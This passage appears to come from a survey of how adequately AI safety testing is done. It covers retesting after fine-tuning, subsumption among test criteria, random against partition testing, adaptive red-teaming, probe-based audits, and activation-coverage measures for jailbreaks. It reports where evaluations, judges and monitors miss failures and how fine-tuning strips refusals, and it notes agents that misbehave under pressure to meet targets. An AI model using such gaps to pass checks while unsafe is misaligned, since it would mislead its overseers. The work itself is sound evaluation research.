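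Knowing the subject of the training data isn't enough to predict how much the training will damage a model's safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared two medical versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The original model gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of high-risk medical queries, compared with 4.8% for one medical version and 61.2% for the other.

A fine-tuned model sometimes needs new tests as well as a rerun of the old ones. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts about fair lending, the share of responses that justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model also did badly on these prompts, but few people would have asked it to decide on loans.

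New generations of a model raise the same problem, though their architecture may change too. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) searched for attacks on four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Only 1.4–7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation worked on another. Yet the newer models weren't always safer. A fresh search succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2 and 33.7% against Gemma 3, although the study used too few runs to show that the difference was significant. A developer who tried only the old attacks on Gemma 3 could easily have thought it much safer than it was.

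### Rules for when to test again

A positive rule would specify when a developer may rely on old results for a new version. It could be based on training compute, elapsed time, benchmark scores or similarity between the two versions' internals. Company policies already use some of these criteria.

*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, quotes a threshold of "4x or more in Effective Compute", a measure that adjusts training compute for better training methods. A model's safety can change well below that threshold. Seth and colleagues trained their coding model for a single pass over a small dataset, using a tiny fraction of the original training compute, and it stopped refusing most harmful requests.

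Lowering the compute threshold doesn't solve the problem. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. After four passes over the data, the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, though some of this gap is noise from sampling the responses. The versions used the same amount of compute, so no compute threshold could distinguish them. A compute threshold would also miss the change when a model is connected to tools, because that requires no training.

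A rule based on time, such as retesting every six months, fails if the model changes the day after a test. Customers may not know that it changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) quotes Google's documentation for an automatically updated model name, which "always points to the latest stable model". A fixed schedule is still useful for a model that never changes, because attackers learn new techniques and the effort e in the earlier tests becomes outdated.

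Capability benchmark scores can miss a loss of safety, even though they measure the model itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that calls for another risk assessment after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". But when Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 medical consultations, its score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, while its refusals on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. *SPQR* (2025) also reports that after other harmless fine-tuning, quality often held steady or improved while harmful behaviour returned.

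Using a safety benchmark as the trigger would catch the medical model, but the choice of benchmark matters. After medical fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Measuring the lending model's general refusal rate would also have missed most of what went wrong.

The last candidate is to keep old results if the model's internals have barely changed. Comparing weights isn't enough, because giving a model tools doesn't change its weights. Small changes to the weights can also matter a lot. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that safety training depends on sparse regions of the weights, so fine-tuning could damage those regions while the weights as a whole stay very similar.

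Comparing activations is more informative. Gupta and colleagues found a direction associated with refusing in each model's activations. Low activation along it predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76–0.86. But restoring the activation to its level in the matching chat prevented 13–90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and mostly by stopping the model from using tools. The rest still happened even though the activation now matched its level in the chat.

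A large change in any of these measures is a good reason to test again, but a small change is a poor reason to skip retesting, because each measure can change very little while safety gets much worse.

### When old results can count

Some arguments for reusing results are sound. If a developer copies a system to another server with the same weights, prompts and settings, the old results should still apply, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. The same is true if the developer rewrites the weights in a way that preserves the computation.

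Suppose a developer adds a filter that replaces some chat responses with a refusal. For any single prompt, this can't make a harmful response more likely, so an earlier upper bound on the rate of harmful responses still holds. But earlier results on helpfulness don't carry over, because the filter may block harmless answers. The upper bound also may not hold for an agent, which might react to a blocked action by trying something worse.

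Other arguments need new data. Gringras decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if it changed the average score by less than two points. This is a sensible way to justify reusing results about common behaviour, provided the developer tests the particular model. It doesn't work for rare failures, because a scaffold that raised a model's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 trials to 20 in 1,000 would still change the score by less than two points.

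The developer also has to choose carefully which old tests to repeat. *V3AST-Bench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 as coding agents on 719 combinations of task and surrounding software. Attacks succeeded only against the older model in 227 combinations and only against the newer one in seven. A developer who repeated only the tests that Opus 4.6 had failed would have found all the improvements but missed all seven new failures.

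Overall trends don't settle the matter either. In the benchmark of agents under pressure to meet targets, newer models misbehaved less than their predecessors in five of nine pairs and more in four, but most of these changes were within sampling error. The two clearest increases in misbehavior were from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

Chen recommends certifying a group of agents again after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rules. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly recommends testing each update in the configuration that developers will deploy, including its memory and tool policies. Requiring fresh evidence after every change may be impractical, since developers often edit system prompts. A less demanding approach is to accept old results when there is a good argument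 that they still apply. For a corrected spelling mistake in a system prompt, that argument could be one sentence and a rerun of a small random sample of the old tests, while giving an agent access to a bank account would require much more.

The configuration should also include length of use. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that agents' refusal rates shifted unpredictably as researchers added text to the context, rising for some models. Evaluators therefore need a separate argument before they treat tests on short conversations as evidence about tasks that run for days.

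Weyuker's three negative axioms can then give way to one positive requirement:

Adequacy applies only to a particular version of a system in a particular setting. Even if C(p, s, t, o, e) is true, results from p count towards the claim s about a different p′ only if the developer gives evidence that the difference does not matter for s.

To apply this, people need to know which model version a result describes. *Silent Updates* finds that seven of nine providers publish quantitative safety results, but argues that they lack a reliable way to tie those results to the exact model a customer uses. Developers should therefore publish each result with a fixed identifier for the weights and a record of the system prompt, tools and settings.

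## When one criterion is stricter than another, and whether it finds more failures

After fixing the version and setting to test, a developer still has to choose a criterion, and the stricter of two may look safer. Software researchers compare strictness by subsumption. Criterion A subsumes criterion B if, for every system and specification, every test set that satisfies A also satisfies B.

Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage. Every line of a program either runs every time or belongs to some branch, so tests that take all the branches also run all the lines. TU Delft's *Criteria subsumption*, a page from a software testing course, gives this example and adds that path coverage subsumes branch coverage. Statement coverage doesn't subsume branch coverage. The museum's discount step takes $2 off for members and does nothing for anyone else, so a test with one member runs every line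 of it, but branch coverage also requires a test with a non-member.

Many pairs of criteria can't be ranked this way. For the original ticket program, branch coverage and requirement coverage each accept tests that the other rejects, so neither subsumes the other.

Testers would prefer an ordering in which one test set is at least as strong as another if it exposes every faulty program that the other exposes. Hierons, in *Comparing test sets and criteria in the presence of hypotheses*, explains why this ordering is nearly useless. Suppose the second set contains an input that the first lacks. Some possible program fails only on that input, so only the second set exposes it. The first set is therefore at least as strong only if it contains all of the second, and no two practical criteria guarantee that. Subsumption ranks many more pairs, but Zhu and colleagues warn that it does so "without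 regard for what is really of interest", which is whether the tests find faults.

### How a stricter criterion can find less

Suppose a category of harmful requests contains 10,000 prompts, and a model fails on 200 of them. Criterion B requires one prompt from the category. Criterion A requires one prompt from a 500-prompt benchmark inside the category, and the benchmark contains none of the 200 prompts the model fails on. Any test set with a benchmark prompt also has a prompt from the category, so A subsumes B. But if a tester picks one prompt at random from those each criterion allows, the test finds a failure 2% of the time under B and never under A.

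*A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1993) proves that subsumption doesn't guarantee better fault detection. In this example, both criteria require one test, and A only adds a restriction on where that test comes from. If the benchmark had contained all 200 failures, A would have found one 40% of the time. A subsumes B either way, so a developer can't tell from subsumption which case applies.

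The bad case is quite likely for a published benchmark, because developers may already have fixed the failures on its prompts.

### When one criterion properly covers another

Frankl and Weyuker proposed stronger relations that do have implications for detection. They considered criteria that divide the inputs into groups, which may overlap, and require a test from each group. Criterion A properly covers criterion B if a tester can form all of B's groups by combining A's groups, using each of A's groups at most once.

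Frankl and Weyuker (1993), in *Provable improvements on branch testing*, state what this guarantees. If a tester picks one random test from each group, the tests for A are at least as likely to find a fault as the tests for B. The probability of finding one is

M = 1 − (1 − m₁/d₁)(1 − m₂/d₂) … (1 − mₖ/dₖ),

where dᵢ is the number of inputs in group i and mᵢ is the number of those that cause failures.

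The benchmark criterion doesn't properly cover B, because its 500 prompts are only part of the category's 10,000. Also requiring one prompt from the other 9,500 fixes this, because the two groups together make up the category. The chance of finding a failure is then 1 − (1 − 0/500)(1 − 200/9,500), or about 2.1%, slightly higher than B's 2%.

When the groups don't overlap, the failure rate of the whole category is a weighted average of the groups' failure rates, so at least one group has a failure rate at least as high as the category's. One test in each group is therefore at least as likely to find a failure as one test in the category.

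However, the guarantee does not account for the number of tests. The repaired criterion requires two tests, and two random prompts from the whole category would find a failure 4.0% of the time.

The rule against using a group twice matters when categories overlap, as they often do in lists of AI risks. Suppose 100 prompts about phishing emails each count as fraud, cybercrime and impersonation, and each of those categories contains one other prompt. The model fails on 10 of the phishing prompts and on nothing else. Testing one random prompt from each category finds a failure about 27% of the time. Now suppose the criterion instead requires one random phishing prompt and all three of the other prompts. This new criterion subsumes the old one and takes four tests instead of three, but it finds a failure only 10% of the time, because it tests phishing once, while the old one nearly always tested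 it three times.

Frankl and Weyuker also compared several proposed improvements on branch coverage, including data-flow and mutation testing. Most were guaranteed to do better than branch coverage on two measures of detection, but some criteria could do worse than others that take much less effort to apply.

Experiments on real programs have also had mixed results. In a study described by Zhu and colleagues, Frankl and Weiss generated many adequate test sets for nine small programs. All-uses, a data-flow criterion that is usually stricter than branch coverage, was the more effective of the two on five programs, and on four when they compared test sets of similar size. So most of the advantage didn't come from running more tests, but on about half the programs there was no clear advantage.

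### Tests chosen without the criterion

*A formal analysis of the subsume relation between software test adequacy criteria* (Zhu, 1996) showed that whether a stricter criterion finds more failures depends on how testers use it. In Zhu's prior testing scenario, testers know the criterion and choose tests to satisfy it. In the posterior scenario, they choose tests without knowing it, and the criterion only determines when they stop. Zhu proved that subsumption does guarantee better detection in the posterior scenario, measured by either the chance of finding a fault or the expected number of errors found.

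The idea behind the result is to compare two testers who run the same sequence of tests, one stopping when the tests satisfy A and the other when they satisfy B. Because A subsumes B, tests that satisfy A also satisfy B. The first tester therefore stops no earlier than the second and finds every failure the second finds.

In the earlier example, suppose the tester draws prompts at random from the category of 10,000. Under B, the tester stops after one prompt, while under A, the tester continues until drawing a benchmark prompt, which takes about 20 draws on average. The tester draws a failing prompt before any benchmark prompt with probability 200/(200 + 500), or about 29%.

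| How the tester chooses prompts | Chance of a failure under B | Chance of a failure under A |
|---|---|---|
| To satisfy the criterion | 2% | 0% |
| At random from the category, until the criterion is satisfied | 2% | 29% |

A does well in the second row only because it requires more tests. A tester who ignored the benchmark and ran 20 random prompts would find a failure 33% of the time.

A developer who knows the criterion in advance is in the prior scenario, where Zhu's guarantee doesn't apply. If the criterion requires a benchmark prompt, the developer can take one straight from the benchmark, and has a reason to because running one test is less work than running twenty. The posterior scenario better describes outside red-teamers who haven't seen the criterion. But it no longer describes them once somebody shows them which categories are still empty and asks them to fill those. Keeping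 the criterion from the people who write the tests would preserve the guarantee, but this is hard if a regulator or the developer has published it.

### Random tests against tests of every category

A criterion that requires tests from every category takes more work than drawing prompts at random, since somebody has to devise the categories. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, asked whether the work pays off. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random input falls in category i, and θᵢ the failure rate there, so that the overall failure rate is θ = Σ pᵢθᵢ. The chance of finding at least one failure is

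1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

with n random tests, and

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ (1 − θ₂)^n₂ … (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

with nᵢ tests from each category i. Testing by category is known as partition testing when the categories don't overlap.

Duran and Ntafos simulated programs in which about 2% of categories failed almost every time and the rest failed rarely. One test from each of 50 categories was less effective than 100 random tests, which they thought would be cheaper. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they varied the simulation's assumptions to see whether the result would persist. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing with the same number of tests. In one case with 25 categories, 32 random tests were as effective as one test from each category.

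Partition testing can in principle do better than random testing. Suppose a model has 12 equally common categories of request, and always fails in one and never in the others. One test per category is certain to find the failure, while 12 random tests find it 65% of the time. With more categories and equally many random tests, this falls to about 63%.

The advantage also grows when the dangerous categories are rare in ordinary use. When Hamlet and Taylor simulated this, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time in one setting, compared with 48% for random testing. They concluded that partition testing helps only by putting more tests where failures can occur. It mattered much less whether all the inputs in a category behaved alike, which earlier researchers had thought crucial. Dividing safety tests into 50 topics therefore helps little unless failures are concentrated in some of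 them.

Not all later researchers accepted the case for random testing. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, argues that some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. Ntafos (2001), in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, describes a shift of attention towards proportional partition testing, which gives each category a share of the tests equal to its share of use. If every share is a whole number of tests, this is never worse than random testing. With n tests, the chance that a proportional test set misses every failure is the weighted geometric mean of the categories' pass rates, raised to the power n. For random tests, it is the weighted arithmetic mean raised to the same power, and the geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean.

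However, *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* shows that random testing is more efficient than even the most effective systematic method if the analysis behind each systematic test takes long enough. An expert may need an hour to write one careful prompt for an obscure risk, and a program could sample thousands of ordinary requests in that time. Whether the prompt is worth the hour depends on how bad the obscure risk is, which the formulas above leave out because they count every failure equally.

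### Weighting tests by harm

Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, took the cost of failures into account. Let cᵢ be the cost of a failure in category i. The cost-weighted failure rate is

C = Σ cᵢpᵢθᵢ,

which is the expected cost of failures per request. If nᵢ tests in category i produce fᵢ failures, the estimate of C is Σ cᵢpᵢ(fᵢ/nᵢ). When there are no failures the estimate is 0, so what matters is how large C could still be. Zhu and colleagues report the resulting rule: when testing finds no failures, the best allocation makes nᵢ proportional to cᵢpᵢ.

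If the true failure rates θᵢ are small, the chance of a clean run is about e^(−Σnᵢθᵢ), which is below 5% when Σnᵢθᵢ is more than about 3. A clean run therefore rules out sums above about 3 at 95% confidence. Within that limit, C is largest when all the failures are in the category with the largest cᵢpᵢ/nᵢ, which gives an upper bound on C of about 3 times that ratio. For a fixed number of tests, the bound is lowest when the ratio is the same in every category.

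Suppose 10% of requests to a model invite it to praise a bad business plan, and doing so has a cost of 1. One request in 10,000 invites dangerous medical advice, and giving it has a cost of 10,000. Then cᵢpᵢ is 0.1 for praise and 1 for medical advice, so the medical requests should get ten times as many tests even though they are a thousand times rarer.

| Allocation of 1,100 tests | Medical advice | Praise | Upper bound on C after a clean run |
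|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 1 | 1,099 | 0.95 |
| Equal | 550 | 550 | 0.005 |
| In proportion to cost × use | 1,000 | 100 | 0.003 |

A sample that imitates ordinary use barely tests the severe harm, and its bound is about 300 times higher than the best one. Hamlet and Taylor had doubts about partition testing, but they thought it was the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to show up in use.

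It is hard to decide how severe each kind of failure is. If dangerous medical advice were only 100 times as bad as false praise, the best allocation would reverse, with 100 medical tests and 1,000 tests of praise. The frequencies are also uncertain when people cause the harm on purpose, because an attacker who finds one working prompt may send it thousands of times. A developer should therefore publish the severities and frequencies it assumed, so that others can see how far the allocation depends on them. Equal numbers of tests per category, which may look neutral, are the best allocation only if cᵢpᵢ is the same for every category.

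### Fixed benchmarks and adaptive red-teaming

Developers usually don't know in advance which categories contain failures. Adaptive red-teaming therefore uses earlier results to choose later tests. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, Microsoft Research, September 2026) compared this approach with running a fixed set of prompts. In the paper's system, one model (the Challenger) writes a test, the model under test (the Target) responds, and another model (the Judge) decides whether the Target failed.

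The system first tries each of its 12 risk categories. After that, it often chooses the next one by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each category and picking the highest. For a category with f failures in n tests, the number averages (f + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 for five failures in ten tests and about 0.08 for none in ten. The search therefore keeps returning to categories with high failure rates but occasionally rechecks the others.

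Zhang and colleagues used 4,090 existing test cases, some from well-known benchmarks such as HarmBench. They either sent the stored prompts unchanged or let the Challenger draw on them in an adaptive search. Every Target with results from both methods had a higher failure rate under the adaptive search. The gap was largest for agents with tools, which almost never failed on the unchanged prompts.

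In the most detailed experiment, the Target was always Kimi K2.6, and seven models filled the Challenger and Judge roles in all 49 combinations. The table shows how often the Judge recorded a failure.

| Source of the prompts | Average over seven Judges | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts, unchanged | 2.9% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 8.1% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 9.3% | 21.7% |
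| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 9.7% | 27.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 15.0% | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 16.7% | 34.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 12.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 27.7% | 77.0% |

Even the least productive pairing found failures more often than any Judge did with the stored prompts. But the choice of Challenger accounted for 74% of the variation between the 49 runs, so "1,000 rounds of adaptive red-teaming" isn't a definite criterion unless it specifies the attacker. This is a good reason to include the effort e in the definition of adequacy.

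A "failure" could be a false statement, an overconfident answer or a refusal of a safe request. On this family of cases, most of the search's tests targeted overconfidence and falsehoods that spread through later reasoning, so Kimi's 77% failure rate doesn't mean it helped attackers 77% of the time. As with other adaptive testing, the failure rate also doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and call the differences descriptive.

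The failure rate also varied with the Judge. With GPT-5.5 writing the prompts, it was 27.7% when Claude was the Judge and 77.0% when Gemini was. Differences in strictness may explain some of this gap, and the Judge's verdicts steering the search towards different prompts may explain some of it too. In a separate check, six models agreed with 98.9% of Kimi's pass-or-fail verdicts, but Kimi had also written those prompts, so the check doesn't show that Judges would agree about prompts written by GPT-5.5.

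A criterion that requires only one test per category can miss failures. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 would have met this criterion, since they covered all 12 categories, but they found no failures. The 13th test found the first failure, and the search put 58 of the 87 tests after the first 12 into the two weakest categories.

Adaptive search still doesn't subsume a fixed benchmark, because 1,000 adaptive rounds may never include a particular benchmark prompt. It can also find less risk than the benchmark does. On tests of instruction following, Kimi's average risk score (from 0 to 5) was 0.17 with adaptive search and 0.52 with the benchmark. On tests of tool use, Gemini's averages were 0 and 0.26. These averages may rest on few tests, but they are enough that it would be unwise to drop the benchmark.

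If a developer requires the whole benchmark first and an adaptive search afterwards, the combined criterion subsumes each of its parts. Testing to this criterion also finds every failure that the benchmark run found, because it includes that run.

### Audits with and without access to internals

An audit that uses a model's activations as well as its outputs may seem stricter by definition than one that uses only the outputs, because the auditor sees more. Staats and colleagues give conditions under which seeing more means finding at least as many faults. They call one oracle, the check that decides whether a test passes, at least as powerful as another on a set of tests if it catches every fault that the other catches. If both oracles are complete, meaning that they never raise false alarms, then one that observes everything the other observes, and more, is at least as powerful on any set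 of tests.

For AI audits, this requires that both audits judge the same runs of the same tests, that the internals-based audit keep the original output check and add to it, and that neither oracle raise false alarms. If the output-only criterion accepts certain tests with an output check, and the internals-based criterion accepts the same tests with that check plus a probe, then the second criterion subsumes the first. Unlike the benchmark criterion in the earlier example, it also can't find fewer failures, because adding the probe doesn't remove any failure that the output check detects.

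Real audits can easily fail the first requirement, since reading activations takes time that the auditor could use to run more tests. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to one prompt in 500. An output-only audit with 1,000 random prompts has an 86% chance of producing at least one harmful response. If the internals-based audit has time for only 200 prompts, the chance falls to 33%. To match the output-only audit, the outputs and the probe together would have to reveal the problem on about one prompt in 100, five times as often as the outputs do alone. A good probe might achieve this if the model's activations often represent harmful responses that it doesn't give, but the auditor would need evidence that this happens.

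Steering breaks the same requirement. An auditor who alters a model's activations to suppress its recognition of tests is running a different system, and may miss a failure that the unaltered model would show. Steered runs should therefore supplement ordinary ones.

An audit that examines only the activations breaks the second requirement and can't be ranked against an output-only audit. Staats and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sets one of two variables, depending on its input, and always sets it to the wrong value. An oracle that checks only one variable catches the fault on some inputs, and an oracle that checks only the other catches it on the rest. Similarly, a deception probe could miss a model that sincerely gives dangerous instructions.

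False alarms violate the third requirement, and probes produce them. Suppose an output judge correctly flags 8 harmful responses out of 10,000, with no false alarms. Adding a probe catches one more but also flags 200 harmless responses. If reviewers have time to check only 100 of the 209 flags, picked at random, they will confirm about four failures on average, compared with all eight without the probe. They can avoid this loss by reviewing the judge's flags first, but they will then have time to check only 92 of the 201 flags the probe added, of which only one is a real failure.

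The choice of oracle reversed the ranking of two criteria for the earlier two-line program, and it can do so even when one criterion subsumes the other. Staats and colleagues consider a fault that doesn't always affect the output, though every test set satisfying statement coverage triggers it. Statement coverage is certain to catch this fault when the oracle checks internal variables, while branch coverage, the stricter criterion, can miss it when the oracle checks only outputs.

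Subsumption is worth keeping as a way to describe which criterion demands more. A developer who wants to claim that a stricter criterion also finds more failures should have to meet a further condition:

The procedure for the stricter criterion first runs the full old procedure, on the same system and with the same oracle, and keeps every failure that the old procedure finds. Any tests or observations it adds come afterwards.

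This condition guarantees that detection doesn't get worse, but meeting it always costs more. If the budget is fixed, tests for a new criterion have to replace some of the old ones, and the developer needs to measure which tests find more failures for the money.

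## Coverage measured inside the network

A tester with a fixed testing budget can look for prompts that produce activations earlier prompts did not. Several criteria score a test set by the range of activations it produces, in the hope that a wider range will expose more failures. Computing these scores requires access to the model's activations but no oracle.

### Three ways to compute a score

Suppose one layer of a network has four neurons, and a tester runs three prompts. Prompt 2 is a rewording of prompt 1, and prompt 3 is about something else. The table shows each neuron's activation.

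| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

Basic neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation passes a threshold on at least one prompt. At a threshold of 0.5, neurons A and B are covered, so the score is 0.5. At 0.25, C is also covered and the score is 0.75.

Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one prompt. If k is 1, prompts 1 and 2 cover A, and prompt 3 covers C, which is the most active neuron on that prompt despite reaching only 0.4. B is never the most active, so it is not covered. The score is again 0.5, but for a different pair of neurons.

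NLC, the score that failed monotonicity earlier, is based on how the activations are distributed:

NLC = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the average, over all prompts, of neuron i's distance from its mean times neuron j's distance from its mean. A's mean is 0.6, so its distances are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, and its variance, cov(A, A), is (0.16 + 0.01 + 0.25)/3 = 0.14. B and C have variances of 0.02 each. The covariances are 0.05 for A and B, −0.05 for A and C, and −0.02 for B and C. The sum counts each pair twice, so the total is 0.18 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.42.

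Each neuron in a language model has a separate activation for every word fragment in the prompt, so testers have to decide which activations to use. Some average over the whole prompt and others use only the last fragment, so the same prompt can get different scores under the same criterion.

### What the scores were for

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces neuron coverage to DeepXplore, a 2017 tool for testing neural networks. The idea came from code coverage. A fault in a line of code stays hidden if the line never runs, so perhaps a fault in a neuron stays hidden if the neuron never activates. Testers of image classifiers could search for images that activated new neurons, then check whether the classifier mislabelled those images. Later criteria split each neuron's activation range into sections, or counted activations beyond the range seen in training.

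The analogy with code was never very close. The statement coverage axiom makes sense because a line that doesn't run has no effect, but a neuron below its threshold can still affect the answer. Critics also found that some of the scores had little to do with the quality of the model. The evidence was flawed too, because researchers had shown that coverage rises when a test set gains adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail, but adding any new images can raise it.

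### Reworded prompts and jailbreaks

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) set three requirements for a useful criterion. It should give little credit for rewordings, respond strongly to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and behave consistently across models.

For each of four open models, ranging from 125 million to 27 billion parameters, they started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added 500 prompts, either rewordings of the same questions or jailbreaks. The table shows the average rise in each score, measured in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text.

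| Criterion | 500 rewordings | 500 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-10 neuron coverage | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Number of distinct top-1 patterns | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Number of clusters of activations | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 44.0% |

The third criterion in effect counts prompts, because nearly every prompt produced its own pattern of most active neurons. Adding 500 prompts of any kind to 1,500 therefore raised the score by a third. NLC varied widely between models despite an excellent average. Jailbreaks raised its score by 109% on one model and 5% on another. Zhou and colleagues judged neuron coverage and top-k coverage the most dependable.

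Even these two results depend on which layers the tester measures. Replacing 500 of the ordinary questions with jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by an average of 10.7% in the attention layers but lowered it by 0.5% in the feed-forward layers, which process each word fragment separately.

It is also doubtful that the scores reflected danger. The largest rise in neuron coverage from jailbreaks, 24.1%, was on Pythia-12B, a model with no safety training to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may raise coverage in such models because the prompts often contain unusual templates and instructions. If so, a long, strangely formatted but harmless prompt might raise coverage nearly as much.

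The activations contain useful information about jailbreaks. A classifier using them could tell jailbreaks from ordinary questions with 93.6% accuracy on average. A coverage score loses most of this information because it reduces the activations to a single number.

### Typos that matter and typos that don't

Ren and colleagues ran the comparison that the earlier evidence lacked. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a change that didn't affect the model's classification, such as "How" to "Htow". The other had a change that made the model misclassify the text, such as "medicine" to "medicwne". If coverage measures a test set's ability to reveal errors, adding the misclassified copies should raise it much more than adding the others.

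Across models and criteria, adding the copies that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless ones. In models built like GPT, coverage on one criterion, which counts neurons that go above their highest value in training, rose by 21.8 points with the harmless copies and 22.6 points with those that caused errors. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help anyone decide whether a test set is good at finding failures.

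The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, they scored a varied test set higher than sets made by rewording a few of its texts. In 30 of 33, they correctly ranked test sets by how many texts and categories they contained. A tester could often produce the same ranking by counting the categories, but the scores might help when nobody has labelled the prompts.

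Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for failures. Their program altered texts at random. When an altered text raised coverage, the program kept it and made further changes to it. The table shows how many of 10,000 altered texts made the model fail.

| Guidance | Failures |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Activations outside the training range | 1,815 |
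| Activations above the training range | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from neuron coverage alone is small enough to be due to chance. Using all three criteria raised the failure rate by 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, but the detailed results give the higher figure.) Random changes would need about 12,900 attempts to find 2,045 failures, about 2,900 more than guided changes, so guidance is worthwhile only if computing coverage takes less time than those extra attempts. Computing coverage took about 265 seconds for the models in this experiment and over two hours for tasks where the model had to write text.

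### Coverage of safety concepts

*RACC* tries to remove the irrelevant activity before measuring coverage. It works in three stages:

1. Run 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of interest, and record the model's activations in its middle layers. Subtract the average and find the 64 directions along which the activations vary most, using a standard method called principal component analysis.
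2. Score each test prompt x along each direction j. The score is fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ), where vⱼ is the direction, h(x) the prompt's activations and μ the average from the first stage.
3. Calculate coverage from these scores using six criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of directions on which some prompt scores above 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Share of directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
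| Feature intensity coverage | Share of score ranges that some prompt falls in, with ten ranges for each direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of 32 clusters of harmful prompts that are the nearest cluster for some test prompt |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of pairs of directions on which the same prompt scores above 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of clusters that have some test prompt far from their centre |

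Many of the directions seem to correspond to recognisable subjects. In one model, the prompts that scored highest on the fourth direction were questions about how to make weapons at home, and those that scored highest on the ninth were about self-harm.

The researchers compared the six criteria with the five neuron-level criteria from the table of rewordings and jailbreaks. They added different kinds of prompt to a set of harmful requests from two benchmarks and averaged the results over three models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

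| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The neuron-level scores rose most when the researchers added harmless requests, which makes them useless for this purpose. RACC's scores rose most for jailbreaks and barely moved for harmless requests. RACC's average also rose by 52% when a set of 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two, compared with 1% for the neuron-level criteria.

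RACC could therefore help testers choose prompts. In one experiment, half the candidate prompts were rewordings or harmless requests. When the researchers used RACC to pick half of the SorryBench candidates, 70% of those picked were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron-level criteria and an expected 50% for random picking.

The baselines were weak, though. Basic neuron coverage was already between 0.99 and 1.00 before the researchers added anything, so jailbreaks could barely raise it. A higher threshold would have made the comparison fairer.

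RACC also sometimes rewards the wrong prompts. In a case study, the prompt that increased pairwise coverage the most was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It scored above 2.5 on 24 directions and so covered 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs. Someone who wrote prompts to maximise this criterion could end up with many harmless questions that each mention several alarming subjects.

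RACC gives no credit for harmless requests, so even if it worked perfectly, it would be unsuitable as the only criterion for what a model is inclined to do. Testers would still need a separate requirement for requests the model should help with.

### Adding and reordering tests

Neuron coverage, top-k coverage and all six RACC criteria satisfy monotonicity, provided the tester fixes the directions, clusters and thresholds first. Each score counts the items on a fixed list that at least one prompt has covered, so adding a prompt can't lower it.

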